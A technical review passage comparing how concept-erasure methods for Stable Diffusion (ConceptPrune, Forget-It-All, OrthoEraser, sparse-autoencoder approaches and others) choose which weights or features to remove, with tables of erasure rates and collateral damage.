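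The test supports a claim about one kind of matrix in the U-Net, not about feed-forward layers in general. The text encoder's entries also come from feed-forward layers, but they were the least effective on nudity and on all five artists. The value matrices did better than the first feed-forward matrices on two of the four objects and had a slightly lower average score on artists (29.4 against 29.9).

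Later work has interpreted the result more broadly. *ActErase* (2026), which erases concepts by replacing activations, cites ConceptPrune to show that feed-forward layers are promising. It argues that these layers suit targeted edits because they encode specialised visual patterns without the "global interaction overhead" of attention. A feed-forward layer does process each image position separately, but that doesn't make its weights specific to a concept, since the value matrix in an attention layer also processes each token separately.

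### How many weights did each test remove?

The four groups differ greatly in size, so the same percentage removes very different numbers of weights. The table adds the value matrices of self-attention, which the test left out:

| Matrices | Weights | 2% of them | Share needed to remove 0.99 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second feed-forward | 49.6 million | 0.99 million | 2.0% |
| First feed-forward | 99.1 million | 1.98 million | 1.0% |
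| Cross-attention values | 9.6 million | 0.19 million | 10.3% |
| Text encoder, second feed-forward | 28.3 million | 0.57 million | 3.5% |
| Self-attention values (not tested) | 12.4 million | 0.25 million | 8.0% |

The 2% figures are limits for a single timestep, and the final mask combines the weights selected in the first ten. In a feed-forward layer, the activity of the hidden units changes between timesteps, so each step can add new weights. The value matrices receive the same text vectors at every step, so ten steps select the same weights as one. The value-matrix mask therefore cannot exceed 0.19 million weights, and it will usually be smaller because some of the top-ranked weights fail the comparison with the reference prompts.

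The reported masks for the second feed-forward matrices cover 1% to 3% of the weights, or 0.5 to 1.5 million, so they are roughly three to eight times as large as the largest possible mask for the value matrices.

Size can't explain all the results. The first feed-forward matrices have twice as many weights as the second, yet pruning 2% of them erased less of every concept tested. Pruning could remove three times as many weights from the text encoder as from the value matrices, yet it reduced nudity by only 9.1%. The advantage of the second matrices over the first is therefore probably real, at least for this procedure. Their advantage over the value matrices is harder to judge, because the second matrices also lost far more weights.

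Chavhan and colleagues chose the percentage $k$ by testing the second feed-forward matrices, the group that performed best in the comparison. They report no similar search for the other groups.

It isn't clear which percentage the nudity test used. The appendix labels all four results as 2%, but a separate list of settings gives 1% for nudity, and the 94.1% for the second feed-forward matrices matches the main result exactly. If the other three groups used 2%, they did worse than a mask built with a stricter threshold, which would strengthen the case for the second matrices. If all four used 1%, the value mask contained at most 0.10 million weights.

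Chavhan and colleagues left the key matrices out of the comparison after seeing that pruning them distorted objects and textures. That is a reasonable basis for not pruning keys at 2%, but a smaller percentage might have caused less damage. Keys determine how image positions divide their attention among the words, so removing their most influential weights could disrupt the model's use of the whole prompt. The comparison also omits the self-attention layers, although Zaleska and colleagues later steered gender, age and race through them.

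### What the comparison of activations misses

Chavhan and colleagues also investigated why the second feed-forward matrices did best. For each group, they measured the size of the inputs to the matrix with target prompts and with reference prompts, averaged over the timesteps, and plotted the two distributions for the top 1% of inputs. They saw a difference between the means only in the second feed-forward matrices, and concluded that these are the sensible place to prune. They show the difference only in charts and do not quantify it.

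The input to the value matrices must contain the concept, despite this result. That input is the encoded prompt, which is the U-Net's only source of information about the Van Gogh style. If the vectors for "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" were the same as those for "a cat", both prompts would give the same picture. A measure that finds no difference between them is therefore missing the kind of difference that affects the image.

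One likely reason is normalisation, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size. CLIP normalises every text vector before passing it to the U-Net, and the U-Net's transformer blocks normalise every position vector before it enters the first feed-forward matrix. After normalisation, a concept can make some coordinates larger only if others become smaller (apart from a fixed rescaling of each coordinate). Nothing normalises the hidden units that feed the second matrix, so a new concept can raise the activity of many of them at once, and a comparison of sizes will detect it most easily there.

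The same property affects which weights ConceptPrune selects. Its second condition compares the size of each input with and without the concept. In the 16 feed-forward layers, it compares 49,920 hidden units at each of ten timesteps. The value matrices all read the same text vectors, so there are only 768 comparisons for all of them, one per coordinate. A coordinate that passes in one layer therefore passes in all 16.

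Suppose "Van Gogh" slightly changes each of the text vector's 768 coordinates. ConceptPrune can zero at most 15 weights in each row of a cross-attention value matrix, so the other 753 still pass on most of the change. In a feed-forward layer, GEGLU can keep a hidden unit's output near zero until a particular pattern appears. If some hidden units respond mainly to swirling brushwork, deleting their outgoing weights removes much of the layer's contribution to it. Comparing the two kinds of layer by pruning may therefore show where concepts are easiest to remove by deleting individual weights, which is not necessarily where the model holds the most information about them.

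### The same matrices respond better to other edits

Another comparison in the same paper supports this reading. UCE rewrites the cross-attention keys and values instead of pruning them. Chavhan and colleagues list accuracy on the erased class after UCE as 1.4% for parachutes, 0.2% for English springers, 3.0% for French horns and 0.0% for tench, compared with 21.2% to 32.8% on the same four objects after pruning the value matrices. UCE reduced nudity by 85.6%, compared with 46.2% for pruning. Cross-attention therefore has much more control over these concepts than the pruning test suggests.

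The order reverses for styles, where pruning the value matrices gave an average CLIP score of 29.4 on the five artists, lower than UCE's 32.8. If these scores reflect the removal of style rather than damage to the picture, even the small value mask worked better than UCE, a method designed for cross-attention.

UCE can change up to 19.17 million weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether a small edit to attention would be enough. Li and colleagues tested CPE, which trains small gates attached to attention layers, with about 0.08 million parameters in total. It erased parachutes from all 200 test pictures, compared with 93.5% for ConceptPrune, and barely changed the score on everyday captions. CPE also erased garbage trucks and tench completely, but its erasure rate for Van Gogh's style was only 13%. So a very small change around attention can suppress an object, and the number of parameters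 needed depends on the kind of change and the concept as well as the layer.

### What would a fairer test look like?

A fairer test would remove the same number of weights from each group. Raising $k$ to about 10% in the value matrices would match the 0.99 million weights removed from the second feed-forward matrices per timestep. Alternatively, lowering $k$ to about 0.4% in the second feed-forward matrices would remove only 0.19 million weights per timestep, matching the value matrices. The experimenter would also have to fix the size of the final mask, since combining ten timesteps enlarges it in one group but not in the other.

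Pruning equal numbers of weights from each group would still not make the comparison fair, because a single weight may have more effect in one layer than in another. A better comparison would vary $k$ over a wide range in every group and measure, at each setting, how much of the concept remains and how well the model draws other images. One could then compare the groups at settings that damage those other images equally.

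Pruning the value matrices left more of the French horn than pruning the second feed-forward matrices did (31.4% against 1.9%), but it also preserved the other classes slightly better (79.2% against 74.5%). A larger value mask might therefore have erased the horn without harming the other classes more than the feed-forward mask did. For tench, the value mask erased less of the target and also preserved the other classes less well, so a larger one would probably not have helped.

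The test also needs random masks of the same size as a baseline. When Li and colleagues retrained randomly chosen matrices instead of the same number selected by their method, CeFlune, the mean erasure rate fell from 96.83% to 67.11%. The unedited model's rate was 14.17%, so most of the erasure came from the training itself. The random baseline rose to 74.47% when the matrices were chosen to have about as many trainable parameters as the selected ones. These figures don't carry over to ConceptPrune, which zeroes weights instead of retraining them, but its comparison of layers has no random baseline of matched size.

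If pruning the value matrices erased a concept as well as pruning the feed-forward matrices, with equal damage to other pictures, the reported gap would come mostly from the choice of 2%. If other pictures degraded badly before the concept disappeared, that would be good evidence that single weights in the feed-forward layers are more specific to concepts. The test would also need to include self-attention. Its inputs change with the picture, as those of feed-forward layers do, so it doesn't share the main disadvantage of the cross-attention values.

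### Zeroing attention weights to add a subject

*Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reported "concept neurons" in attention layers two years before ConceptPrune appeared at a conference. These neurons are single weights, as in ConceptPrune, but instead of removing a concept, zeroing them makes Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a subject it did not know before, such as a particular cat.

The method needs a few photographs of the subject, usually three to five, and a made-up word for it, $V^*$. The loss $L$ is the model's error in reconstructing the photographs from the prompt "A $V^*$ cat", plus a penalty for getting worse at drawing other cats. It is low when the model can draw the new cat and can still draw cats in general.

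Liu and colleagues then check whether shrinking a weight $\theta$ would reduce the loss. If the weight shrinks to $\alpha\theta$, with $\alpha$ slightly below 1, the loss becomes approximately

$$L(\alpha\theta)\approx L(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}.$$

Shrinking a weight $\theta$ slightly lowers the loss if $\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$ is positive. For a weight of 0.4 and a derivative of 0.5, the product is 0.2, so shrinking the weight by 10% lowers the loss by about 0.02. With a derivative of −0.5, the same change would raise the loss by about 0.02.

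This estimate holds only for small changes, while the method sets weights to zero. Liu and colleagues therefore shrink the weights in several small steps and recompute the derivative each time. A weight counts as a concept neuron if

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta^k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}(\theta^k)>\tau ,$$

where $\theta^1,\dots,\theta^K$ are its values along the way and $\tau$ is a threshold. Since all the weights change together, the score takes some account of how they interact, which ConceptPrune's score does not.

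The mask covered an average of 1.32% of the weights in the attention layers for one subject, 2.43% for two, 4.54% for three and 7.01% for four. These figures depend on $\tau$, just as the size of ConceptPrune's mask depends on $k$, so they don't measure how many weights the model uses to represent a cat.

To test the method, Liu and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and compared it with Custom Diffusion, which trains the key and value matrices, and DreamBooth, which trains the whole denoiser. They used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched the prompt and how much they resembled the subject:

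| | Match with prompt, one subject | Resemblance, one subject | Match with prompt, four subjects | Resemblance, four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 0.344 | 0.731 | 0.238 | 0.597 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.352 | 0.722 | 0.269 | 0.632 |
| Cones | 0.361 | 0.725 | 0.285 | 0.653 |

Zeroing a small share of attention weights worked about as well as training millions of them for one subject, and somewhat better for four subjects. Liu and colleagues also trained the selected weights at full numerical precision instead of zeroing them, and their example pictures look similar either way. They could draw a cat and a wooden pot together by combining the masks for the two subjects.

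It is less clear that these weights are responsible for the cat in the way ConceptPrune's skilled neurons are meant to be responsible for a concept. The model draws the cat only after the weights are zeroed, so they can't store the cat's appearance. They seem instead to have been preventing the model from drawing it. The information about this particular cat comes from the photographs and enters the model through the choice of which weights to zero. The list of those weights takes up 1.43 MB, which is plenty of room for the details of one animal.

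Cones shows that a sparse change to attention layers can control what the model generates, but it doesn't show that attention layers are better for this than other layers, because Liu and colleagues searched only the key and value matrices in attention. They chose these because Kumari and colleagues had found that cross-attention weights changed the most in training. The one layer they illustrate in detail is a self-attention layer, judging by its name in the Diffusers library, so they may have searched more than the cross-attention matrices that Kumari and colleagues trained.

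### Switching off keys and values for a style

The paper that introduced LocoGen, the prompt-swapping method, contains a closer counterpart to ConceptPrune. Basu and colleagues had found that two cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 control style, and they asked whether they could remove a style by switching off only part of those layers.

They wrote one set of prompts with an artist's style and another set without any particular style. From each prompt they took the text vector of the last token of the subject and multiplied it by the key or value matrix. In these layers the result has 1,280 coordinates, and each coordinate is what they call a neuron. They ranked the coordinates by a z-score, which compares the difference between two groups with the spread inside them. In its usual form it is

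$$z_i=\frac{\bar v_i-\bar v'_i}{\sqrt{s_i^2/N_1+s_i'^2/N_2}},$$

where $\bar v_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $i$ over the $N_1$ prompts with the style, and $\bar v'_i$ and $s'_i$ are those over the $N_2$ prompts without it. The coordinates with the largest absolute scores come first, and the team set these to zero while the model generated a picture.

This rule gives a low score to a coordinate with a slightly higher mean but a large spread, whereas ConceptPrune accepts any increase, however small. Because it takes the absolute value, the rule can also select coordinates that fall when the style is present, which ConceptPrune's comparison misses. The scores depend only on text, so calculating them doesn't require generating pictures.

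Basu and colleagues switched off 30, 50 or 100 of the 1,280 coordinates (2.3%, 3.9% or 7.8%). The artist's style faded in their example pictures, and the CLIP score for style fell for several artists. Switching off more coordinates removed more of the style but also lowered the quality of the pictures. They suggest that some coordinates also carry other visual attributes. They conclude that knowledge of a style "can be even more localized to a few neurons".

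The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because it leaves open whether these layers also store the artist's brushwork. Prompt swapping had already shown that the layers control style, so it isn't surprising that disabling the parts that respond most to the artist's name weakens the style. The paper's description doesn't mention a test with randomly chosen coordinates, so part of the effect could come from general damage to the two layers. The quality results show that the selected coordinates affect more than style.

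Still, the change is small. Switching off one coordinate has the same effect as zeroing a row of 768 weights in the matrix. If the team switched off 100 coordinates in each of the four matrices (the keys and values of two layers), it disabled 307,200 weights, fewer than a third of the 0.99 million in a typical ConceptPrune mask. The team concentrated them in two layers that it had reason to think were important. ConceptPrune's test of the value matrices spread at most 192,000 zeros over all 16 layers, which may be another reason it did poorly.

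A more recent method, *NeurErase* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), also looks for neurons in attention. According to Li and colleagues, it identifies concept-related neurons in the value projections of cross-attention and deactivates them during early denoising steps. Researchers therefore still regard the value matrices as a workable place to erase concepts after ConceptPrune. Li and colleagues did not include NeurErase in their comparison of 15 existing methods, so their results don't show how it compares with ConceptPrune.

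NeurErase switches neurons off only in the early steps, even though value neurons that respond to a concept in those steps respond to it equally in the late ones. Only the picture changes between steps, and with it what later layers do with the values. If switching the neurons off early is enough, the model probably settles the concept early and then continues what is already in the picture. ConceptPrune also takes its masks from the early steps, but it zeroes the weights permanently. A fixed value matrix can't behave differently in early and late steps, so a method like NeurErase has to intervene while the model runs, and someone who has the model's weights could leave that intervention out.

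### A concept may be a direction

Both of these methods treat a single coordinate of a key or value as a unit. For a hidden unit in a feed-forward layer, this makes sense because GEGLU acts on each unit separately. Nothing similar happens between the value matrix and the output matrix of an attention head. One can rotate the values of a head by any rotation $R$ and undo the rotation in the output matrix:

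$$W_O W_V=(W_O R^{\top})(R\,W_V).$$

The model then produces the same pictures, but every coordinate of the value vector may mean something different. Suppose that in one head "Van Gogh" adds 1 to each of 100 coordinates. The change has a length of 10, and zeroing two of the coordinates leaves a length of $\sqrt{98}$, or about 9.9. A suitable rotation puts the whole change in one coordinate, so zeroing that coordinate removes all of it. A search for concept neurons would find a clear Van Gogh neuron only after the rotation.

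Training doesn't produce one of these versions at random, and the experiment by Basu and colleagues suggests that some coordinates respond more strongly to a style than others do. But finding few concept neurons in attention layers is weak evidence that those layers store little information about concepts.

Looking for directions instead of single coordinates avoids the problem. Bae, Jo and colleagues analyse the product $W_OW_V$, which describes how a head turns a text vector into what it adds to the picture and is unchanged by such rotations. They decompose it into components, each of which reads one direction in the text vector and writes one direction into the image features. They report that concepts occupy low-dimensional subspaces, or combinations of a few such directions, across the cross-attention heads. When they intervened on a concept's components, the concept changed in the generated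 pictures.

Some methods already erase concepts this way. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes an approach that records a value vector $t$ for the unwanted concept and removes the part of each new value vector $v$ that points in the same direction:

$$v^{\text{erase}}=v-\delta\,\frac{\langle t,v\rangle}{\langle t,t\rangle}\,t .$$

The factor $\delta$ is close to zero unless $v$ and $t$ are similar, so most words keep their values. This operation removes the same part of the value in the rotated and unrotated versions of the head above. But the direction $t$ isn't specific to the concept either. According to the paper, it can include structure that other concepts need, such as artistic texture or the general shape of a face, so the paper proposes a corrected direction.

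No one has shown that feed-forward layers hold more concept neurons than attention layers, because no one has counted both by the same rule with masks of the same size. Studies also define "neuron" differently. It means a single weight in ConceptPrune and Cones, but a row of 768 weights in the experiment by Basu and colleagues. Chavhan and colleagues did find that, among the matrices they tested in Stable Diffusion 1.x, zeroing single weights worked best for erasing most concepts when those weights were in the U-Net's second feed-forward matrices. Edits to cross-attention can also be small and effective, especially when they act along particular directions or only on selected layers.

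These findings fit together if the two kinds of layer handle successive steps of the same process. Cross-attention may add a direction meaning "Van Gogh" to the position vectors, and certain hidden units in the feed-forward layers may then respond to that direction and help produce the brushwork. Removing either step would then weaken the style. One could test this by adding the direction while the model generates an image from the prompt "a cat". If this account is right, the hidden units that ConceptPrune selects for Van Gogh should become more active, and pruning their weights should stop the added direction from changing the style.

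## Does each pruned neuron serve only one concept?

If a hidden unit that responds to Van Gogh's brushwork also responds to other things, deleting its outgoing weights affects those too. Many of the weights that pruning methods delete seem to serve several concepts. Based on counts from one later study, when a method builds masks for ten unrelated objects, about two-fifths of the mask entries are weights that also appear in another object's mask.

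### Small masks and opposite masks

Chavhan and colleagues give two arguments that the pruned neurons are specific to one concept. The first is that the masks are small: those they charted for nine concepts each cover at most about 3% of the second feed-forward matrices. They conclude that a very small part of the network generates each concept.

A small mask can still consist of weights that many concepts use. ConceptPrune considers only the top 2% of each row, or 25 weights in the shortest rows. The same 25 may rank highest for most prompts, because they are large and their hidden units are active in every picture. If each concept's comparison with its reference prompts then kept a random half of them, any two masks would share about half their weights, although each would cover only 1% of the row.

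Chavhan and colleagues' second argument is a control experiment, in which deleting the opposite set of "unskilled" weights damaged the object but kept the style in example pictures. They take this as confirmation that a distinct set of neurons is solely responsible for the concept. However, the two sets cannot overlap, because ConceptPrune sorts hidden units by whether the style makes them more or less active. The experiment separates Van Gogh's style from cats, but a unit that responds to every oil painting would also end up in the Van Gogh set. Testing whether the set is specific to Van Gogh requires deleting it and checking whether the model can still produce a painting in Monet's style.

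The test on ten object classes has a similar gap. Erasing one class left the other nine largely intact, but the classes are as different as churches, chain saws and golf balls. The English springer is the only dog among the ten, so the test cannot show whether erasing it also removes other spaniels.

Gender was harder to isolate, requiring a $k$ of 5% and 20 steps. In some of the failures, the person vanished from the picture, as we would expect if some of the deleted weights are used to draw both men and women.

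### Erasing Van Gogh also weakens other painters

Chavhan and colleagues report that erasing one artist degrades similar artists' styles only minimally, but Li and colleagues found considerable damage. They erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then generated 100 pictures for each of five other artists (Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Munch and Warhol) and five objects (apple, cup, sofa, bicycle and dog). The table below includes AdvUnlearn, a method that retrains part of the model.

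| Method | Van Gogh not detected | Other artists not detected | Objects not detected | CLIP score, other artists | CLIP score, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.7% | 31.54 | 30.38 |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5% | 39.2% | 0.9% | 28.44 | 29.07 |
| UCE | 43.5% | 12.8% | 1.1% | 31.10 | 30.58 |
| ESD | 90.0% | 37.0% | 0.7% | 29.05 | 28.98 |
| AdvUnlearn | 92.0% | 27.2% | 0.7% | 29.93 | 30.06 |
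| CeFlune | 100.0% | 22.8% | 3.0% | 24.93 | 27.38 |
| SAeUron | 100.0% | 54.6% | 100.0% | 14.02 | 14.87 |

When ConceptPrune was used to erase Van Gogh's style, it made the other artists' styles undetectable in 39.2% of pictures, while the objects were almost unaffected. The difference from ESD is 11 pictures out of 500 and could be chance. UCE did much less damage but left Van Gogh's style in more than half of the pictures. AdvUnlearn erased Van Gogh's style more thoroughly than ConceptPrune and damaged the others less, so erasing it doesn't require that much damage to other painters' styles.

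The choice of prompts is a likely explanation. ConceptPrune compares "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" with "a cat", and these differ both in the painter and in whether the picture is a painting. The comparison therefore selects hidden units for visible brushstrokes or canvas texture, which the model also uses for the styles of Monet and Munch. If the reference prompt were "a cat in the style of Monet", many of these units would probably be left out of the pruning mask.

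Average CLIP scores alone could understate the damage to other artists' styles. ConceptPrune lowered the average CLIP score for these artists by about 10%, while the share of undetected styles rose sixfold. The detector checks only for the style, whereas the CLIP score also reflects the subject, so a picture that keeps the subject but loses the style still gets most of its score.

The two measures can also rank methods differently. The detector identified other artists' styles more often after CeFlune than after ConceptPrune, but CeFlune's pictures matched their prompts less closely. After SAeUron, the CLIP score fell to 14 and the pictures had little to do with their prompts, yet the detector identified the right artist in 45% of them. The top-ten rule is evidently lenient when a picture is badly damaged, so 39.2% may understate how many pictures in other artists' styles ConceptPrune damaged.

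### Combining masks for several objects

Overlap matters more when a developer erases several concepts at once. ConceptPrune takes the union of their masks, and Chavhan and colleagues checked the result on everyday captions. *Forget-It-All* reports a stricter test on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The team erased five object classes together (garbage truck, cassette player, tench, English springer and chain saw) and measured accuracy on the five classes that should have remained:

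| Class to preserve | Unedited | ConceptPrune | UCE | Forget-It-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 93.5% | 48.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% |
| Golf ball | 98.2% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 81.7% |
| Church | 86.9% | 51.0% | 75.0% | 68.9% |
| French horn | 98.4% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 86.4% |
| Gas pump | 94.7% | 22.5% | 75.2% | 67.9% |
| Mean of the five | 94.3% | 53.7% | 72.9% | 76.4% |

ConceptPrune reduced accuracy on the erased classes to 2.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on the preserved classes by about 40 percentage points. Gas pumps almost disappeared, even though they were not meant to be erased.

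A union of five masks deletes several times as many weights as one mask, so some of this could be general damage. But general damage would probably have affected the five classes more evenly, and French horns lost only 14 points while gas pumps lost 72. The gas pump class may be easier to damage, or it may share shapes and materials with the erased trucks and chain saws. Testing a random mask of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

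### How Forget-It-All chooses weights

The method in *Forget-It-All* prunes the same second feed-forward matrices as ConceptPrune, but it selects weights more strictly. Let $X_j$ be the activity of hidden unit $j$ across image positions, and let $Y_i$ be output $i$ of the layer. The score of the weight between them at one timestep is

$$U_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2\cdot|\cos(X_j,Y_i)| .$$

The first two factors make up the Wanda score that ConceptPrune uses. The cosine lowers the score of a weight whose input varies independently of the output it feeds.

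The method computes this score for pictures with the concept and for pictures of the surroundings alone, and then takes

$$S_{ij}=\max(0,\;\mu_c-\mu_b-\sigma_b),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are the mean scores with and without the concept, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation without it. Suppose a weight scores 10 on average without golf balls, with a standard deviation of 2. If its mean with golf balls is 11, $S_{ij}$ is zero. If it is 15, $S_{ij}$ is 3. ConceptPrune, which accepts any increase, would let the weight through in both cases.

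After combining the scores across timesteps, the method keeps a weight only if it ranks near the top of both its row and the whole layer. The cutoff ranges from the top 0.7% to the top 3%, depending on the concept. Each concept has its own mask.

The method then combines the masks by counting, for each weight, how many of the $C$ masks contain it. If the count reaches $\lceil\alpha C\rceil$, the method treats the weight as "concept-agnostic" and leaves it in place. It sets weights that appear in fewer masks to zero. For objects, $\alpha$ is 0.6, so with ten targets it keeps a weight if at least six masks contain it. For artists, $\alpha$ is 0.8, so with five targets the threshold is four masks.

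This rule partly compensates for reference prompts that describe an empty scene. Hidden units that respond to any foreground object appear in the masks for both golf balls and churches, so counting how many masks include each unit identifies them.

### How many weights do the masks share?

*Forget-It-All* gives the number of protected weights for several values of $\alpha$ when the targets are the ten object classes. Each value corresponds to a minimum number of masks, so the figures also measure overlap:

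| Weights contained in at least | Count | Share of all selected weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mask | 207,571 | 100% |
| 2 masks | 42,562 | 20.5% |
| 4 masks | 6,014 | 2.9% |
| 5 masks | 2,853 | 1.4% |
| 6 masks | 1,348 | 0.6% |
| 8 masks | 127 | 0.06% |

About a fifth of the selected weights belong to more than one mask. These shared weights make up a larger fraction of the masks' combined size, because a weight in five masks counts once in the table but five times in that total. The total is between 267,000 and 304,000. The exact figure is unknown because the count for three masks is missing. Shared weights make up between 38% and 46% of the total. They would make up less than 10% if masks of the same sizes had been placed at random.

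These ten classes are unrelated and were chosen by a stricter rule than ConceptPrune's. With ten dog breeds, or with hundreds of classes, a weight would have more chances to appear in another mask. But few weights respond to nearly everything. Most sharing is between two or three classes, so the masks contain a good deal of information about which object the prompt names.

The few widely shared weights have a large effect on everyday pictures. When the team deleted all the selected weights, accuracy on the ten erased classes fell to 1.6%, and the CLIP score on everyday captions was 28.32, compared with 31.42 for the unedited model. Leaving the 1,348 most widely shared weights in place raised the score to 29.46, recovering about a third of the loss, while accuracy on the erased classes rose only to 1.9%. The rest of the loss came from deleting weights that fewer than six masks contain. Leaving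 6,014 weights in place raised the score to 29.78, but accuracy on the erased classes rose to 5.2%.

The rule covers only concepts on the list of targets. If garbage trucks are on the list but buses aren't, a weight that helps to draw both appears in only one mask, so the method deletes it. With a single target, the threshold would be one mask and the rule would protect every selected weight, so a developer who only wants to erase Van Gogh couldn't use it. That developer could instead build masks for concepts to preserve, such as other painters, and remove the weights in those masks from the Van Gogh mask.

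### Results for many concepts

Erasing all ten object classes at once with the new method cut average accuracy from 90.3% to 1.9%, compared with 7.3% for ConceptPrune and 8.6% for UCE. The new method also had the highest CLIP score of the three on everyday captions (29.56, against 27.93 and 29.25). Despite its low average, ConceptPrune clearly failed on one class, golf balls, which still appeared in 33.2% of pictures.

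*Forget-It-All* differed only slightly from ConceptPrune when erasing five artists together. The CLIP score on the erased artists was 27.45 for *Forget-It-All* and 27.90 for ConceptPrune, and the FID on everyday captions was 16.7 and 18.4, respectively. The comparison doesn't include any artists the model was supposed to keep, so it cannot show whether the stricter masks solve the problem Li and colleagues found.

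The team then erased up to 50 classes. Image quality declined as the number grew, but by the team's own standard it was acceptable up to 45. The team expects more damage with hundreds of concepts, because the combined masks would cover more of the matrices. If each concept had weights that nothing else used, erasing more concepts would harm only pictures that contain those concepts.

*Forget-It-All* also extends the earlier comparison between kinds of layer, because it applies its selection rule to self-attention, which Chavhan and colleagues had left out. These are the results when the method prunes each group of matrices for all ten objects:

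| Matrices pruned | Accuracy on the erased classes | CLIP score on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|
| Second feed-forward | 1.9% | 29.46 |
| First feed-forward | 7.0% | 27.82 |
| Cross-attention keys | 38.9% | 29.74 |
| Cross-attention values | 73.4% | 30.83 |
| Self-attention keys | 78.4% | 30.72 |
| Self-attention values | 80.8% | 30.91 |

Pruning the second feed-forward matrices again erased concepts most effectively, while pruning self-attention barely erased anything. The paper does not give the sizes of these masks. The attention matrices are smaller, so at equal percentages they would have lost fewer weights. Pruning them also did less harm to everyday pictures in every case, so their masks could be made larger. But self-attention would need a very large improvement to get from 80.8% to anywhere near 1.9%.

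### Looking for features instead of neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. Networks can have such neurons because concepts can correspond to overlapping combinations of neurons, which lets a layer represent more concepts than it has neurons. Geva and colleagues found that a typical hidden unit in a language model's feed-forward layers matches several patterns.

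In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that polysemantic neurons make precise erasure impossible at the level of single neurons. They point out that existing methods often degrade image quality when they erase concepts. This evidence is indirect, since a method can also degrade images by changing too many weights. The overlap between masks in *Forget-It-All* is better evidence for the claim.

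The alternative they and others pursue is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation $x$, it computes

$$f(x)=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{act}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{pre}} .$$

Training makes $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $f(x)$ at zero. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature adds to the activation. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, even where a neuron doesn't. To erase a concept, they find the features that become active with it and reduce their strength.

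The three methods below apply this idea to different parts of the model:

| Method | Activations that the autoencoder rewrites | What happens to the selected features |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Output of a transformer block in the U-Net | Suppressed during generation |
| OrthoEraser | Apparently those of one layer in the text encoder | Subtracted during generation, sparing related features |
| Concept Acupuncturist | What one block of the U-Net adds to its input | Reduced in training targets, which the block then learns |

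None of them decomposes the hidden units of a feed-forward layer, where ConceptPrune works. A transformer block's output combines self-attention, cross-attention and the feed-forward layer, so a "nudity" feature found in that output could come from any of the three.

### SAeUron

Cywiński and Deja introduced SAeUron in 2025. Li and colleagues list its intervention as ten linear maps and 52.45 million parameters. One transformer block has ten linear maps, four in each of its two attention layers and two in its feed-forward layer. An autoencoder that rewrites 1,280 numbers with a dictionary of 20,480 features has 52.45 million parameters. These figures suggest that Li and colleagues tested a dictionary for just one of the widest blocks.

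In their reproduction, SAeUron severely damaged the model no matter which of the six concepts it erased. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell to between 12.83 and 14.45, about half the unedited model's score.

The collapse was so uniform that the intervention seems to have been too strong or unsuited to this version of the model. Overlap between particular features seems a less likely cause, because erasing tench and erasing nudity should then have harmed different things to different degrees. The result still shows that editing sparse features can do far more damage than pruning.

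### OrthoEraser

In *OrthoEraser*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that features also overlap, and try to protect the ones most at risk. Working mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they choose a layer by measuring how strongly attention links words such as "naked" to the nouns they describe, and find the strongest signal in layer 10. Two details suggest that the method edits the encoded prompt and leaves the U-Net alone. The attention they measure is between words in the prompt, which attend to one another in the text encoder. The dictionary also has 3,072 features, four times the size of its input, so the input is 768 numbers wide, like CLIP's text vectors.

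The method first ranks features by how often and how strongly they are active, and selects those with the largest difference between sensitive and harmless prompts. It then removes the selected features from the activation, runs the encoder again and notes which other features change most, which Shi and colleagues call "coupled" features. Finally, it subtracts from the activation only the part of the sensitive direction that is at right angles to all the coupled features.

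For example, suppose each activation consists of two numbers, the direction for nudity is $s=(1,0)$ and the direction for skin texture is $b=(0.6,0.8)$. An activation with two units of nudity and one of skin texture is $h=2s+b=(2.6,0.8)$, and its component along $b$ is 2.2. Subtracting $2s$ leaves $(0.6,0.8)$, whose component along $b$ is 1. The texture's own contribution is intact, but any later layer that reads the activation along $b$ now receives less than half of the signal it had.

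To prevent this, OrthoEraser removes from $2s$ the part that lies along $b$, which leaves $(1.28,-0.96)$. Subtracting that gives $(1.32,1.76)$. The length along $b$ is still 2.2, as intended, but the length along $s$ has fallen only from 2.6 to 1.32, so about half of the nudity signal remains. The method therefore has to subtract more than the calculated amount. In this example, subtracting about twice that amount would bring the signal to zero. Shi and colleagues settled on three times the calculated amount, because smaller factors left some harmful content and larger ones began to change the meaning of the picture.

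On the risky prompts that other studies also use, suppressing the selected features cut the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected from 646 to 5, compared with 121 for ESD and 186 for UCE. Suppressing the same number of random features left 598, so the selection matters. Amplifying the selected features raised the count to 691. The CLIP score on everyday captions was almost unchanged, at 31.33 against 31.34 for the unedited model. Violence was harder to remove, and its rate fell from 40.1% to 15.6%.

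Protecting the coupled features appears to account for much of this precision, but the evidence may come from comparing two different methods. Shi and colleagues report 17 detections, a CLIP score of 30.87 and an FID of 16.64 for direct suppression without that protection. They list the same three figures for SNCE, an earlier method that intervenes on one or a few neurons. If the comparison is with SNCE, other differences between the methods could explain the improvement.

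### Concept Acupuncturist

OrthoEraser and SAeUron both intervene while the model runs, so anyone who has the weights can leave the intervention out. The intervention also takes time. Xiahou and colleagues found that SAeUron made each picture take 73% longer on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that can draw a picture in a single step.

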